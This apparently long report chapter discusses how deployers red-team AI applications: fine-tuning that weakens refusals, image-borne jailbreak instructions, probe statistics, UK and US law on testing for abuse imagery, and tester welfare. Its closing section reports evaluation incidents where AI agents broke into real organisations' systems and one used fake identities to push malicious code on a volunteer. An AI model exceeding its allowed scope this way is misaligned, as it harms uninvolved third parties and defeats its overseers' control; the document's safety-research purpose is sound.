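The form of the input can matter a great deal. A Microsoft team tested a model that accepts pictures and text and replies in text. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the testers placed malicious instructions on an image. An image editor should therefore have a high cap for sexual images of real people and a low one for weapons. The same reasoning suggests the highest cap for images of children, but that is also where the law restricts testers most.

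### When the developer's results stop applying

The case for a lower cap on weapons depends on the developer's results still holding for the application, and they may not. The developer might have tested the model behind a filter that the pharmacy's version lacks, or the supplier might have replaced the model since. New instructions don't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but they can still change how it answers, as the companion app illustrates. Fine-tuning is more worrying because it changes the weights, and with them the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

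This can happen even when the new training data is harmless. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a test on three open models from Meta and Alibaba. The researchers fine-tuned each model for one pass on Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then sent the models the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test set, with no jailbreak, and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for a fully harmful one.

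The average scores were 0.300 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.204 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 0.224 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The researchers call these a substantial increase over the scores before fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned pruned versions of the models, with some weights removed to reduce harmful answers. Those scored 0.036, 0.083 and 0.153. Pruning therefore helped the smallest model much more than the largest, and a supplier would have to do it before the pharmacy received the model.

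This is a serious warning for the pharmacy, but it doesn't predict how the pharmacy's own application would behave. A score of 0.300 doesn't mean the model complied with 30% of the requests, because many half-useful answers can produce the same average as a few complete ones. The average also mixes different kinds of harm, so it can't show whether safeguards weakened as much for requests about weapons as for milder ones. The models are older and much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers tested them without the filters that a deployed application would have.

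Other studies support this. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that attacks on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B succeeded more often after fine-tuning on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or computer code, and more often still when the data also contained harmful examples. *DataShield* (2026) found that after harmless fine-tuning, models' internal representations of harmful and harmless requests were still clearly separate, but the models had become more inclined to comply. So the pharmacy can't protect itself just by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. If it fine-tunes the model on ten thousand polite conversations about prescriptions, the supplier's weapons tests were run on a model it no longer uses.

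### A few severe probes as a check

Defenders of the fitted cap reply that the pharmacy can check whether a safeguard still works without repeating the developer's whole programme. It can send a few severe probes to both the finished assistant and the supplier's unaltered model. IMDA recommends a similar comparison, since an application should be at least as safe as the model it is built on. If the supplier's model refuses every request and the assistant answers three, the pharmacy's changes are the likely cause.

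A handful of probes can detect that the changes have badly damaged a safeguard, but will probably miss slight damage. If fine-tuning has pushed the failure rate up to 30%, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives ten independent probes about a 97% chance of revealing the problem. If the rate is 2%, as in the earlier example for level 4, the chance is only about 18%, and the pharmacy would need 149 probes to raise it to 95%.

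The probes must also vary in form. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the effect of harmless fine-tuning on small models' safety differed by training language and by model. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, became less likely to comply with plain harmful requests but more likely to comply with adversarial ones. A tester who sent only plain requests would have concluded that fine-tuning had made it safer. The pharmacy should include disguised requests, some of them in Spanish if it serves customers in Spanish.

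None of this has to take much work. IMDA advises deployers to run simple tests on a small representative set of prompts even for risks that don't seem material. A benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, offers 100 prompts in each of twelve categories, including indiscriminate weapons. Because the prompts are public, a model may do better on them than on unfamiliar requests, but they are a quick way to notice a collapse in its safeguards. OWASP says testers can check a content filter with hand-written examples, without first getting the model to produce anything malicious. The pharmacy could test its outgoing filter this way to learn whether it would stop a dangerous answer if the model ever gave one.

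The reply is a partial concession to those who want tests as severe as real attacks. A plan with even twenty probes about chemical weapons no longer caps severity below level 4 in that category. Instead, it limits the number of severe probes and relies on the developer for the thorough search. If the assistant runs on an unaltered model, the pharmacy can reasonably keep that number small or even leave the category out. Once the pharmacy has fine-tuned the model, omitting the category is hard to defend, and the pharmacy should repeat the check each time it retrains the model or the supplier replaces it.

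## The case for stopping at the legal line, and who may test beyond it

The owner of the image editor has good reason to find out whether someone could use it to make sexual images of a child. The direct way to find out is to ask it for one. But if the editor produces one, the tester has made child sexual abuse material, which is a crime in Britain and, with some exceptions, in the United States.

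One response is that ordinary testers should stop wherever producing or holding the output is an offence, and that only people with the state's permission should go further. Supporters of this view may accept that the forbidden tests are useful but doubt that companies should decide for themselves who runs them. Anyone caught with illegal images could claim to have been testing, and the police might find the claim hard to disprove. If the state names the testers in advance, no one else can use that excuse. The state can also set conditions on how testers store the images and who sees them. A small number of testers might be able to cover many products, because many products run on the same few models.

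Britain wrote this approach into law in 2026, although nobody can use it yet. The United States has no federal equivalent.

### A line that cuts across the severity scale

The legal line does not match the four-level severity scale, so it is not a severity cap in itself. Instructions for a chemical weapon belong at level 4, yet AI developers openly test their models for them and publish the results. A sexual cartoon of an invented child would probably do far less harm, but possessing it can be a crime in England and Wales.

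*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares UK and US law on CSAM and NCII, which is intimate imagery of a real adult made or shared without that person's consent. Three of the four researchers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that is helping to design the British rules on testing. The table shows how the law treats AI-generated material of both kinds.

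| Act | CSAM, US federal law | CSAM, England and Wales | NCII, US federal law | NCII, England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating it | Offence | Offence | No offence | Offence |
| Possessing it | Offence in some cases | Offence | No offence | No offence |
| Distributing it | Offence | Offence | Offence | Offence |
| Making a tool for it | No offence | New offence | No offence | New offence |
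| Providing instructions for it | No offence | Offence | No offence | No offence |
| Exemption for testers | None | Not yet usable | None | Not yet usable |

An image counts as NCII only if the person in it has not consented, so the image editor's testers can upload a photograph of an adult colleague who has freely agreed and see whether the editor will remove his clothes. With a stranger's photograph, the same test would be an offence in England and Wales if the editor produced the image, and might be one even if it refused. According to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026), requesting such an image has been a crime in the UK since 6 February 2026. A plan that caps only the severity of outputs would not cover the request. Consent can't make a CSAM test lawful.

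Text can also be illegal. In England and Wales it is an offence to possess a manual on abusing children, and Mai and colleagues note that the offence extends to help with making AI-generated abuse images. A tester there who got the companion app to explain how to groom a teenager could end up possessing an illegal document. US federal law on CSAM, by contrast, covers only images.

The pharmacy's testers will rarely come close to committing any of these offences, since their assistant only writes about medicines and handles orders. For the same reason, the legal line is of little use to them as a cap. They could ask the assistant about chemical weapons ten thousand times without committing one, so they would still need a cap that fits the application.

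When a product does come near the line, it is difficult to stop exactly there because testers can't choose how the system answers. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to remove it. Before Parliament changed the law, its *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) described how difficult it was to test products without accidentally committing an offence.

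This risk grows quickly with the number of probes. Suppose a certain kind of request gets an illegal image out of the editor in 1% of attempts. As in the earlier example of level 4 probes, a tester needs about 300 clean results to show that a failure rate is below 1%. At that rate, the chance that 300 independent probes produce at least one illegal image is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A thorough test would therefore be lawful only if the product were already safe, which is what the tester is trying to find out. The offences may require knowledge or intent, but someone who deliberately sends 300 such requests could hardly claim to be surprised by the result. So ordinary testers have to stop some way short of the legal line.

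### Synthetic images in US federal law

American law is more permissive than British law about images of invented children because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or depict an identifiable real child. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which bans obscene synthetic CSAM.

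"Obscene" has a legal definition here, from the 1973 case *Miller v. California*. A work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues point out that this judgment depends on context, not just on the image. A company therefore can't build a filter that reliably keeps a test within the law, and a jury might disagree with the company's lawyers about any particular picture.

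A federal appeals court ruled on a related question in August 2026. Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, of making hundreds of photorealistic sexual images of young children with Stable Diffusion, an image generator he had installed on his laptop, and of sending such material to a minor. They concede that none of the images behind the charges depicts a real child.

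As Judge Lee explained in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Supreme Court decided in 1969 that people have a right to possess obscene material at home. In 1990 it let states ban the possession of CSAM that shows real children, even at home. The appeals court concluded that the 2002 decision prevented it from treating images of invented children the same way, so it upheld the dismissal of the possession charge.

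This is little help to a company's red team. The charges of producing and distributing the images, and of transferring them to a minor, still stand, and a successful probe produces such an image. In El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil*, a Colombian newspaper report on the case, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, warns that people can still face prosecution if they produce the material, download it from someone else or take it out of the home. The ruling is also limited to the facts of Anderegg's case and binds only the federal courts in one part of the country.

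It may not last, either. Lee and one of his two colleagues wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court to reconsider its 2002 decision, because AI images are now practically indistinguishable from records of real abuse. The newspaper also reports that the case did not settle what happens if an image model was trained on real abuse images, since its output might then have a real victim. Testers can seldom rule this out for a model they didn't train.

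Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) also requires online platforms that become aware of CSAM to report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation. The case against Anderegg began with a report from Meta, the owner of Instagram. A company that operates such a platform might have to report images that its own testers made, so its test plan needs a procedure for handling illegal output.

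### Exemptions and other laws in the states

No federal exemption allows companies or researchers to produce CSAM in a test. Sources disagree about whether any state has one. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their laws on possessing CSAM. Mai and colleagues, writing more than a year later, list no testing exemption in any state.

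Mithani's account is more specific. Mai and colleagues condense all the states into a single entry, so they could easily have missed a clause in one statute. But Mithani doesn't quote the Arkansas law, and a company there shouldn't rely on an exemption until a lawyer has read the statute. A state's exemption gives no protection against federal prosecution, which makes the disagreement less important.

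Some states have also passed laws about tools for producing CSAM. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM. In Tennessee, it is a crime to knowingly possess or produce a tool designed for that purpose. A red team could come close to breaking such laws if it retrained an image model to see how easily an offender might do so.

Minnesota's law forbids the owner of a website or other service to let users "nudify" an identifiable person, which means altering a picture to make the person appear undressed. Services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user are exempt. Because the law applies regardless of the owner's intent, the owner of an easy-to-use image editor has a strong reason to test whether customers could use it to nudify a classmate.

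### The British testing defence

The UK government acknowledged in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies could not test whether an AI system produces child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images or extreme pornography without breaking the law or running a significant legal risk. Developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

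Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* are meant to solve this problem. Since 29 June 2026, section 111 has allowed the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, to create a defence for people who test technology with official authorisation. They may investigate whether someone made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, or whether people could use it to do so. The second purpose covers ordinary red teaming. The section is not limited to bare models or unreleased products, so authorised testers could examine a finished application with its filters in place.

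Section 111 doesn't protect anyone by itself, however. The minister must first draft regulations, consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the draft. The minister can then authorise particular organisations without a further vote. Each authorisation can carry conditions, and the minister may change, suspend or withdraw it. The regulations can also set fees for testers to cover the government's costs, and fines for authorised testers who break the conditions.

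Section 112 lists the offences to which the defence can apply. For England and Wales, they include:

- making, distributing or possessing indecent images of children, and possessing prohibited images such as cartoons
- possessing a manual on child abuse
- sharing an intimate image of an adult, or creating or requesting a fake one
- possessing extreme pornography, or pornographic images of strangulation
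- publishing obscene material, or sending indecent messages over a public network

The last of these is important because testers usually reach an AI model over the internet. The section also lists corresponding offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland. An earlier version of the bill covered only CSAM. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote to a fellow peer that the government had widened it to include advice on grooming, extreme pornography and NCII.

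The list contains no terrorism or weapons offences. If a probe about explosives produced a document that British terrorism law forbids people to hold, authorisation under section 111 would not protect the tester. The list also omits the new offence that Mai and colleagues describe, which concerns tools that make fake intimate images of adults. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation.

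One of the listed offences restricts how testers attack a product as well as what they ask it for. The Act creates an offence, not yet in force, of making or adapting a program, file or service for use in creating CSAM, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. An ordinary image editor would not count, because nobody made it for that purpose. But if the editor's red team fine-tuned a copy of its model on suitable pictures to find out how much effort an offender would need, that copy might well be illegal, even if the team never generated an image with it.

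The Act provides a defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and a red team might argue that its work prevents crime. Ministers don't appear to think this argument is enough. They put the same offence on the list in section 112, which would hardly be necessary if companies could already rely on that defence.

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation among those who will receive permission. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* refers to a small number of organisations. AISI and the Home Office will consult experts from industry, law enforcement, child protection and universities on the conditions, which are meant to prevent leaks, set clear limits on the tests and protect the testers' wellbeing.

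In November 2026, Mai and colleagues described the defence as not yet operational. Until it is, a British company that generates CSAM in a test has no more protection than it had before the Act. A British authorisation would be a defence only to the listed British offences, so a company with testers or servers in the United States would still have to obey US law. In the European Union, a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and CSAM applies from 2 December 2026, and before testing there, companies need to establish whether the ban allows it.

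### Who would test the applications?

The main weakness of the British arrangement may be that it relies on a few testers. The argument for fitting a cap to the application is that instructions, filters and fine-tuning change how a model behaves. An authorised charity might therefore test one popular image model thoroughly and still know little about the hundred photo apps that run on it. AISI concedes that checking base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly when people can download a model and run it on their own computers.

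The regulations could reduce this problem. Ministers might authorise a specialist company to test applications for many clients, as penetration testers do for banks. The image editor's owner could then send the company each new version and receive a report without holding an illegal image. But someone would have to pay, and the owner could skip the testing, because the Act permits it but does not require it.

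According to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*, Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the reform but said that testing should be mandatory. The same report cites an Internet Watch Foundation count of 426 AI-related abuse cases in 2025, up from 199 in 2024.

Her argument is strongest for the companies least interested in safety. A voluntary scheme will attract developers who already want to find their faults, but careless ones can ignore it. However, if ministers imposed a duty to test while only a handful of organisations had permission to do it, companies would have to queue or the tests would become superficial. The government would also have to decide whether the duty covered every product that can produce a picture or only those with a realistic risk of misuse.

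### The case for a federal safe harbour

In the United States, Pfefferkorn, who co-authored a July 2025 Stanford report on AI-generated CSAM, wants Congress to pass a safe harbour, a legal promise not to pursue people who test in good faith and within set conditions. According to Mithani, she argues that the public benefits if big AI companies make their generative models as safe as they can, because tens of millions of people use them every day. Under current law, the companies' red teams work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders can try whatever they like.

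Removing dangerous material from the training data may not stop a model from producing it. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, warns that a model can combine what it has learned, so one that can draw children and naked adults can probably also draw sexual images of children. One remedy would be to filter out one of these two kinds of image as well, for instance pictures of children.

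A team that includes Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, has tried something similar with a harmless combination. They filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, and the model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses. The result is preliminary and may not carry over to sexual images, but it gives companies a reason to test in some way whether filtering has worked, rather than assume it has.

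Legal uncertainty also affects people who are clearly acting in good faith. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his organisation would do more red teaming if it were clearer which parts are legally risky. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, the engineers can't inspect the failures themselves and have to wait for feedback from partners with authority to store and review CSAM. According to Mithani, NCMEC is the only group that the federal government has authorised to handle the material.

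The executive branch could give testers some protection without a statute. The Department of Justice could promise in a published "comfort letter" not to prosecute red teaming. In 2022 it adopted a comparable policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The president could also issue an executive order. Either would be quicker than a statute, but a later administration could withdraw it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's executive orders on AI within days of taking office.

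Individual companies could also negotiate private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn thinks this wouldn't scale. Such agreements would suit a large developer with its own lawyers much better than the small firm behind an image editor.

A federal statute would be harder to undo, but it would still have to address state law, because a promise from federal prosecutors doesn't bind a prosecutor in Tennessee.

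The main worry about a safe harbour is that offenders would pose as safety researchers. Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a particular company's employees and contractors. Someone caught with illegal images could then not defend himself by saying he had been testing a chatbot in his spare time.

The drawback of this restriction is that it lets companies choose who examines them. An academic who suspected that a company's image model was unsafe could test it lawfully only with that company's agreement. Under the British scheme the minister chooses the testers, so an independent charity could qualify even if a developer disliked it. But it is slower, and it works only if officials can judge applicants and check on them afterwards. An American law could combine the two approaches by protecting a company's own testers and a short list of outside bodies.

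Pfefferkorn has also heard the argument in Congress that a safe harbour would help large technology companies when they deserve punishment. This objection has some force if immunity is broad, because a company could then describe any illegal image on its servers as a test. It is much weaker against a narrow law that covers only planned tests and leaves the company liable for what its product does for customers. Pfefferkorn recommends a short bill like the REPORT Act of 2024, which extended how long companies must keep their reports to NCMEC and passed the Senate by unanimous consent.

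### Grok and the limits of legal risk as an explanation

These questions became more pressing in early 2026, when Ofcom opened an investigation into the use of Grok to create sexualised images and CSAM. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Mondaq reports that the British data protection regulator and the European Commission also began inquiries. Ofcom could act because the chatbot was part of a social network, but the Online Safety Act did not clearly cover standalone chatbots. On 16 February the government announced that it would close this gap.

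A safe harbour for testers might have helped xAI find the weakness before its users did for images of children, where a successful test could have been a federal crime. Legal risk is a poor explanation for missing it with images of adults. US federal law makes it an offence to distribute NCII but not to create it, and an image of a consenting adult isn't NCII. State laws vary, but a few volunteers and their photographs would have been enough to test whether Grok would undress people on request.

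Outsiders have run direct tests on similar products. Mai and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put faces onto nude images. About 70% complied, and the rest refused because of some kind of safeguard. A company has better access to its own product than any outsider, so it could have run such a test much more easily.

A poor result with adults would also have been a warning about children. By Thorn's reasoning, a system that readily undresses an adult and can also depict a child is dangerous even if nobody has asked it to combine the two. The company could have restricted the feature on that evidence alone, without producing any illegal images.

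Legal risk may still have discouraged xAI from testing further, but without knowing what the company tested before release, it is hard to say how much difference a safe harbour would have made. The episode is better evidence for mandatory testing than for immunity, because lawful tests could have found the most visible part of the failure.

Some companies say they already do some of this work. In 2024, CivitAI, Meta and Microsoft were among those that committed to Thorn's "Safety by Design" principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material. Few companies explain publicly how they test, and Mithani suggests that fear of legal consequences may be one reason. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether lawful methods are good enough, or whether some companies already take legal risks that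 others avoid.

### Terms of service and anti-hacking law

Testers who stay well away from illegal images may still have their accounts suspended, because AI developers' terms of service commonly prohibit the kinds of request that a red team sends. Some researchers also feared legal action if they ran such tests or published the results. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) draws attention to these risks and calls on developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith.

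This barrier applies regardless of how severe the output is. A researcher might lose an account over a few hundred attempts to make a chatbot write insults, which are legal and only level 1 on the scale. A law that let authorised testers generate CSAM wouldn't remove the barrier either. Section 111 can provide a defence to criminal offences, but it doesn't oblige a developer to give anyone an account.

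The Justice Department's 2022 policy offers researchers only partial reassurance. It covers security research, which may not include trying to get a chatbot to encourage self-harm. It also applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company could still bring a civil claim or close the researcher's account.

A deployer can fix this fairly easily because it already has a contract with its supplier. Before the pharmacy's testers send hundreds of messages about poisoning a relative, the pharmacy should get the supplier's written permission, which should name the test accounts, subjects and dates. Otherwise the supplier might mistake the test for a real attack and cut off the assistant while customers are using it.

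## What harm the testing itself can do

The pharmacy's testers can legally ask its assistant about poisons and chemical weapons as often as they like, but they might decide not to because the tests can still cause harm. Testers and reviewers may find the answers distressing. A person in a test image may never have agreed to appear in it. Dangerous text can leak from the test records, and an AI agent can damage systems that have nothing to do with the test.

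These harms justify a severity cap only if they grow with severity and if testers have no better way to reduce them. Most of the alternatives make a test less realistic, so a planner has to compare their drawbacks with those of a cap.

### Distress to testers and reviewers

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical work on red teamers' mental health, and many of the warnings come from studies of content moderators, who review what people post on online platforms. Some moderators develop post-traumatic stress disorder. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 188 moderators in which those who saw distressing material more often also reported more lasting distress.

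Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming carries a risk beyond that of content moderation, because red teamers have to play the offender and help create harmful material, while moderators only look at it. They gathered no new data from red teamers and rely on comparisons with other occupations. For example, some actors who played patients with depression for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms. The closest comparison is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker when they communicated with her only by text, which is how most people test chatbots. The experiment makes short-term stress among red teamers plausible, but it is poor evidence of lasting harm.

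For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 content workers in the summer of 2023, nine of them red teamers, and interviewed 22, of whom seven did some red teaming. Some described intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and moral injury, which is the distress of having acted against one's own values. One had to study white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers talk. Some testers felt worse about themselves the better they were at making a model misbehave.

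The survey averages are less alarming. Respondents rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5, between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Sleep was worse among people who spent more hours a week with the material (a correlation of 0.357) and among those who worked longer without a break (0.430). Both correlations are moderate, and most respondents were moderators. Red teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on such content, while most respondents spent 30 to 40. The researchers report no comparison between people who worked on milder material and those who worked on more severe material.

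The best direct measurements come from Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans look down on. For 45 minutes, the participants tried to get chatbots to insult people like them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Their distress and negative feelings rose sharply during the task, and they came to think that others valued their group less. Their personal self-esteem didn't change. Five had reactions, such as a pounding heart or a sense of shame, that were bad enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. None later reported lasting distress, and 14 wished the session had been longer.

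Most of these probes would be level 1 on the four-level scale, which even the strictest cap allows, so a cap would not have prevented the distress they caused. The scale measures the harm an answer could do in the world, not its effect on the tester. A joke about her own family might upset a tester more than a dry paragraph about nerve agents.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from 45 minutes of frustrating work. The researchers chose people who had already suffered from the stereotype, which probably increased the effect, but they turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, which probably reduced it. They tested only one kind of content, so the study can't show whether more severe content would have caused more distress.

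The medium seems to matter too. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people who work in or close to red teaming in China. They described the strain as particularly strong with images and video, especially when they had to label graphic or pornographic material. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. Overall, the evidence supports limiting testers' hours and protecting them from graphic images more than it supports capping severity. But a tester who spends months on realistic conversations about child abuse or suicide may well need more protection than these studies can show.

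### Protecting staff without a lower cap

Informed consent is the easiest measure to adopt. Kim and colleagues warned applicants about the content in advance, let them stop at any time and promised full pay either way. One participant left ten minutes early. Testing becomes somewhat less realistic if the people who decline are those who would have noticed the most. Employees may also consent less freely, because they may worry about losing their jobs if they refuse an assignment. One of the workers in Zhang and colleagues' study suggested asking new staff what they could tolerate and offering them other work.

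Pendse and colleagues recommend giving each tester a variety of projects, as some managers do for social workers. Rotation limits exposure, but a tester who changes subject every week never becomes an expert in any subject, and her attacks will be weaker than a determined offender's. Rotation can also shift the burden to someone else. *Organization Matters* reports an engineer's account that men on her team who disliked testing for AI pornography left or moved to other work, until women did all of it. Managers thought women were less likely to quit. This is mainly one person's account, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women, but any company that reassigns everyone who complains could get the same result. A rota shared by everyone would avoid this.

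Blurring images, removing their colour or covering faces makes them easier to look at. Among Zhang and colleagues' respondents, those who worked longer without a break found these tools more useful. The attack stays just as realistic, but the result is harder to judge. One worker looked at images unfiltered because he needed the context, while another couldn't work without a black-and-white filter. Someone reviewing the image editor's results has to decide whether a face is recognisable, which she can't do if software has covered it. She could start with a blurred version and uncover only the part she needs.

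Some red teamers prefer to send prompts from a prepared list. One told Zhang and colleagues that he was reassured by not having invented the requests himself. Working from a fixed list makes the test much less realistic, because the tester doesn't adapt the prompts to the system's answers as an attacker would. Prepared lists suit routine checks of each new version better than a search for unknown weaknesses.

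Automated judges spare reviewers less distress than one might expect. Suppose the pharmacy sends 1,000 probes about poisoning and gets 20 harmful answers. Its judge catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which makes 49 false alarms. Reviewers who check every flagged answer read 67 answers instead of 1,000, but they still see 18 of the 20 harmful ones.

If the reviewers trusted the judge, they would not have to see any harmful answers, but the pharmacy would report a failure rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. Reading a random 20 of the flagged answers is a reasonable compromise. About five of them would be harmful, and the reviewers could use that proportion to roughly correct the reported rate. Somebody also has to label harmful examples before a classifier can learn to recognise them, which one interviewee in *Organization Matters* compared to a chicken-and-egg problem.

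### Harm to the people in test images

A cap does more to protect people who appear in test images. Mai and colleagues hold that generating a new sexual image of a victim is itself another violation. Suppose a woman suspects that someone has trained a model to make nude pictures of her and uploaded the model to a public website. The website's operators could check most directly by generating pictures with the model and comparing them with a photograph of her. If she is right, the check produces new intimate images of her.

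A company should prohibit testers from creating sexual images of real people without their consent, even though US federal law doesn't prohibit creating such images of adults. Even a picture kept on a locked computer for an hour could leak, and the woman in it would almost certainly refuse if anyone asked her. A tester might still object that nobody is harmed if the picture never leaks, and no experiment will settle that moral disagreement.

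The cap barely restricts the image editor's owner, since consenting adults can take the place of strangers. Invented faces are less safe than they appear, because a tester can't be sure that they resemble nobody. Mai and colleagues describe a study of six face-generating systems, in which every system produced some faces that closely matched real people in its training data. Human reviewers rejected some of the matches, so the study doesn't prove that the systems had copied anyone.

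Researchers can sometimes examine an image model without producing a picture. One method is to feed random noise through the model and use its internal activity to classify what somebody has trained it to make. Another is to measure how accurately the model reconstructs harmless pictures of things it shouldn't have learned to draw. These methods avoid the harm completely and can suggest that a model is specialised for abuse, but they can't show whether the finished editor, with its instructions and filters, would refuse a customer's request. They also require access to the model's internals, which the editor's owner may not have if it rents the model from a supplier.

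Many image generators build up a picture in steps, so a tester who controls the software could also stop generation once the editor has accepted the request. This shows whether the editor refuses, but not how explicit the picture would have been or whether the person would have been recognisable. It also leaves any filter that checks finished pictures untested. These limits are worth accepting for images of people who haven't consented, but unnecessary for images of consenting adults.

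### Dangerous text in logs, datasets and papers

Every successful probe leaves a record. If the pharmacy sends 300 probes about poisons and 2% succeed, its log contains six sets of instructions. The model's supplier and the company that hosts the judge may also have copies, and engineers may include more in their messages to each other about the fault.

Evidence that such records cause harm is mostly anecdotal. *Organization Matters* reports the account of a tester at a Chinese outsourcing firm, who said his team had generated fake weather-disaster reports with some entertaining details added. Managers who saw the reports considered using them on social media to promote the product. Records can therefore be misused by colleagues who don't understand what they are for, as well as by thieves.

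As with any failure, only the added harm matters, so a stolen copy of an answer that anyone can get from the assistant in a minute gives an attacker little. The list of requests that worked is probably more valuable, at least until the pharmacy repairs the fault, because it would save him the search. Instructions from a powerful model tested without its safeguards could add more harm, since an outsider might have no other way to get them. In that case the danger does grow with severity, and a cap removes it by ensuring that nobody produces the text.

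Deleting the model's full answers reduces the danger without making the attack less realistic, but afterwards nobody can check whether the judge was right or show an engineer exactly what went wrong. Keeping only the request may not be enough, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. The pharmacy could let only one or two people see the full answers, delete them once it has confirmed that the problem is fixed, and keep the verdicts in its ordinary records.

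Testers can also limit the length of the answers. A chemist might recognise from the first few lines that the assistant has started to give real help with a weapon, and the pharmacy doesn't need the rest of the answer to know it has a problem. But a short extract can mislead, because some answers begin helpfully and then turn into a refusal or nonsense. The method doesn't work for questions about medicines, because a single wrong number at the end of a long, sensible answer could kill someone. A length limit therefore makes sense at level 4 but makes very little sense below it.

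Publishing the findings raises a similar problem. Mai and colleagues distinguish between describing tricks that offenders already use, which adds little danger, and constructing new attacks, which offenders may learn from. In computer security, researchers usually tell the owner of a faulty product first and publish once the fault is fixed. This works badly for services that exist to undress people in photographs, because their owners profit from the fault and would use the warning to avoid detection. It should work well for the pharmacy, which wants its assistant fixed. Its testers could publish the type of weakness and the failure rate without the prompts or the answers, although this would make their work harder for other researchers to check.

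### Agents that act outside the test

An agent can do harm during a test, and in 2026 several did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's network and find hidden information. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner, the machines were online, and the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

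In August, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) described a different set of incidents. The institute had given agents internet access on purpose, since human attackers have it and the agents needed to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

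| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Runs reviewed | 141,006 | 122 |
| Runs with attacks or other unsanctioned actions | 6 | 10 |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Developers' usual safeguards against misuse | Off | Off |
| Harm found | Three organisations breached | No resulting real-world harm identified |

The two rates, about 0.004% and 8%, aren't comparable because Anthropic searched a very large collection of varied tests for break-ins, while AISI counted every unsanctioned action in a single exercise with open internet access. AISI's figures also differ greatly by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the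 same day as AISI.

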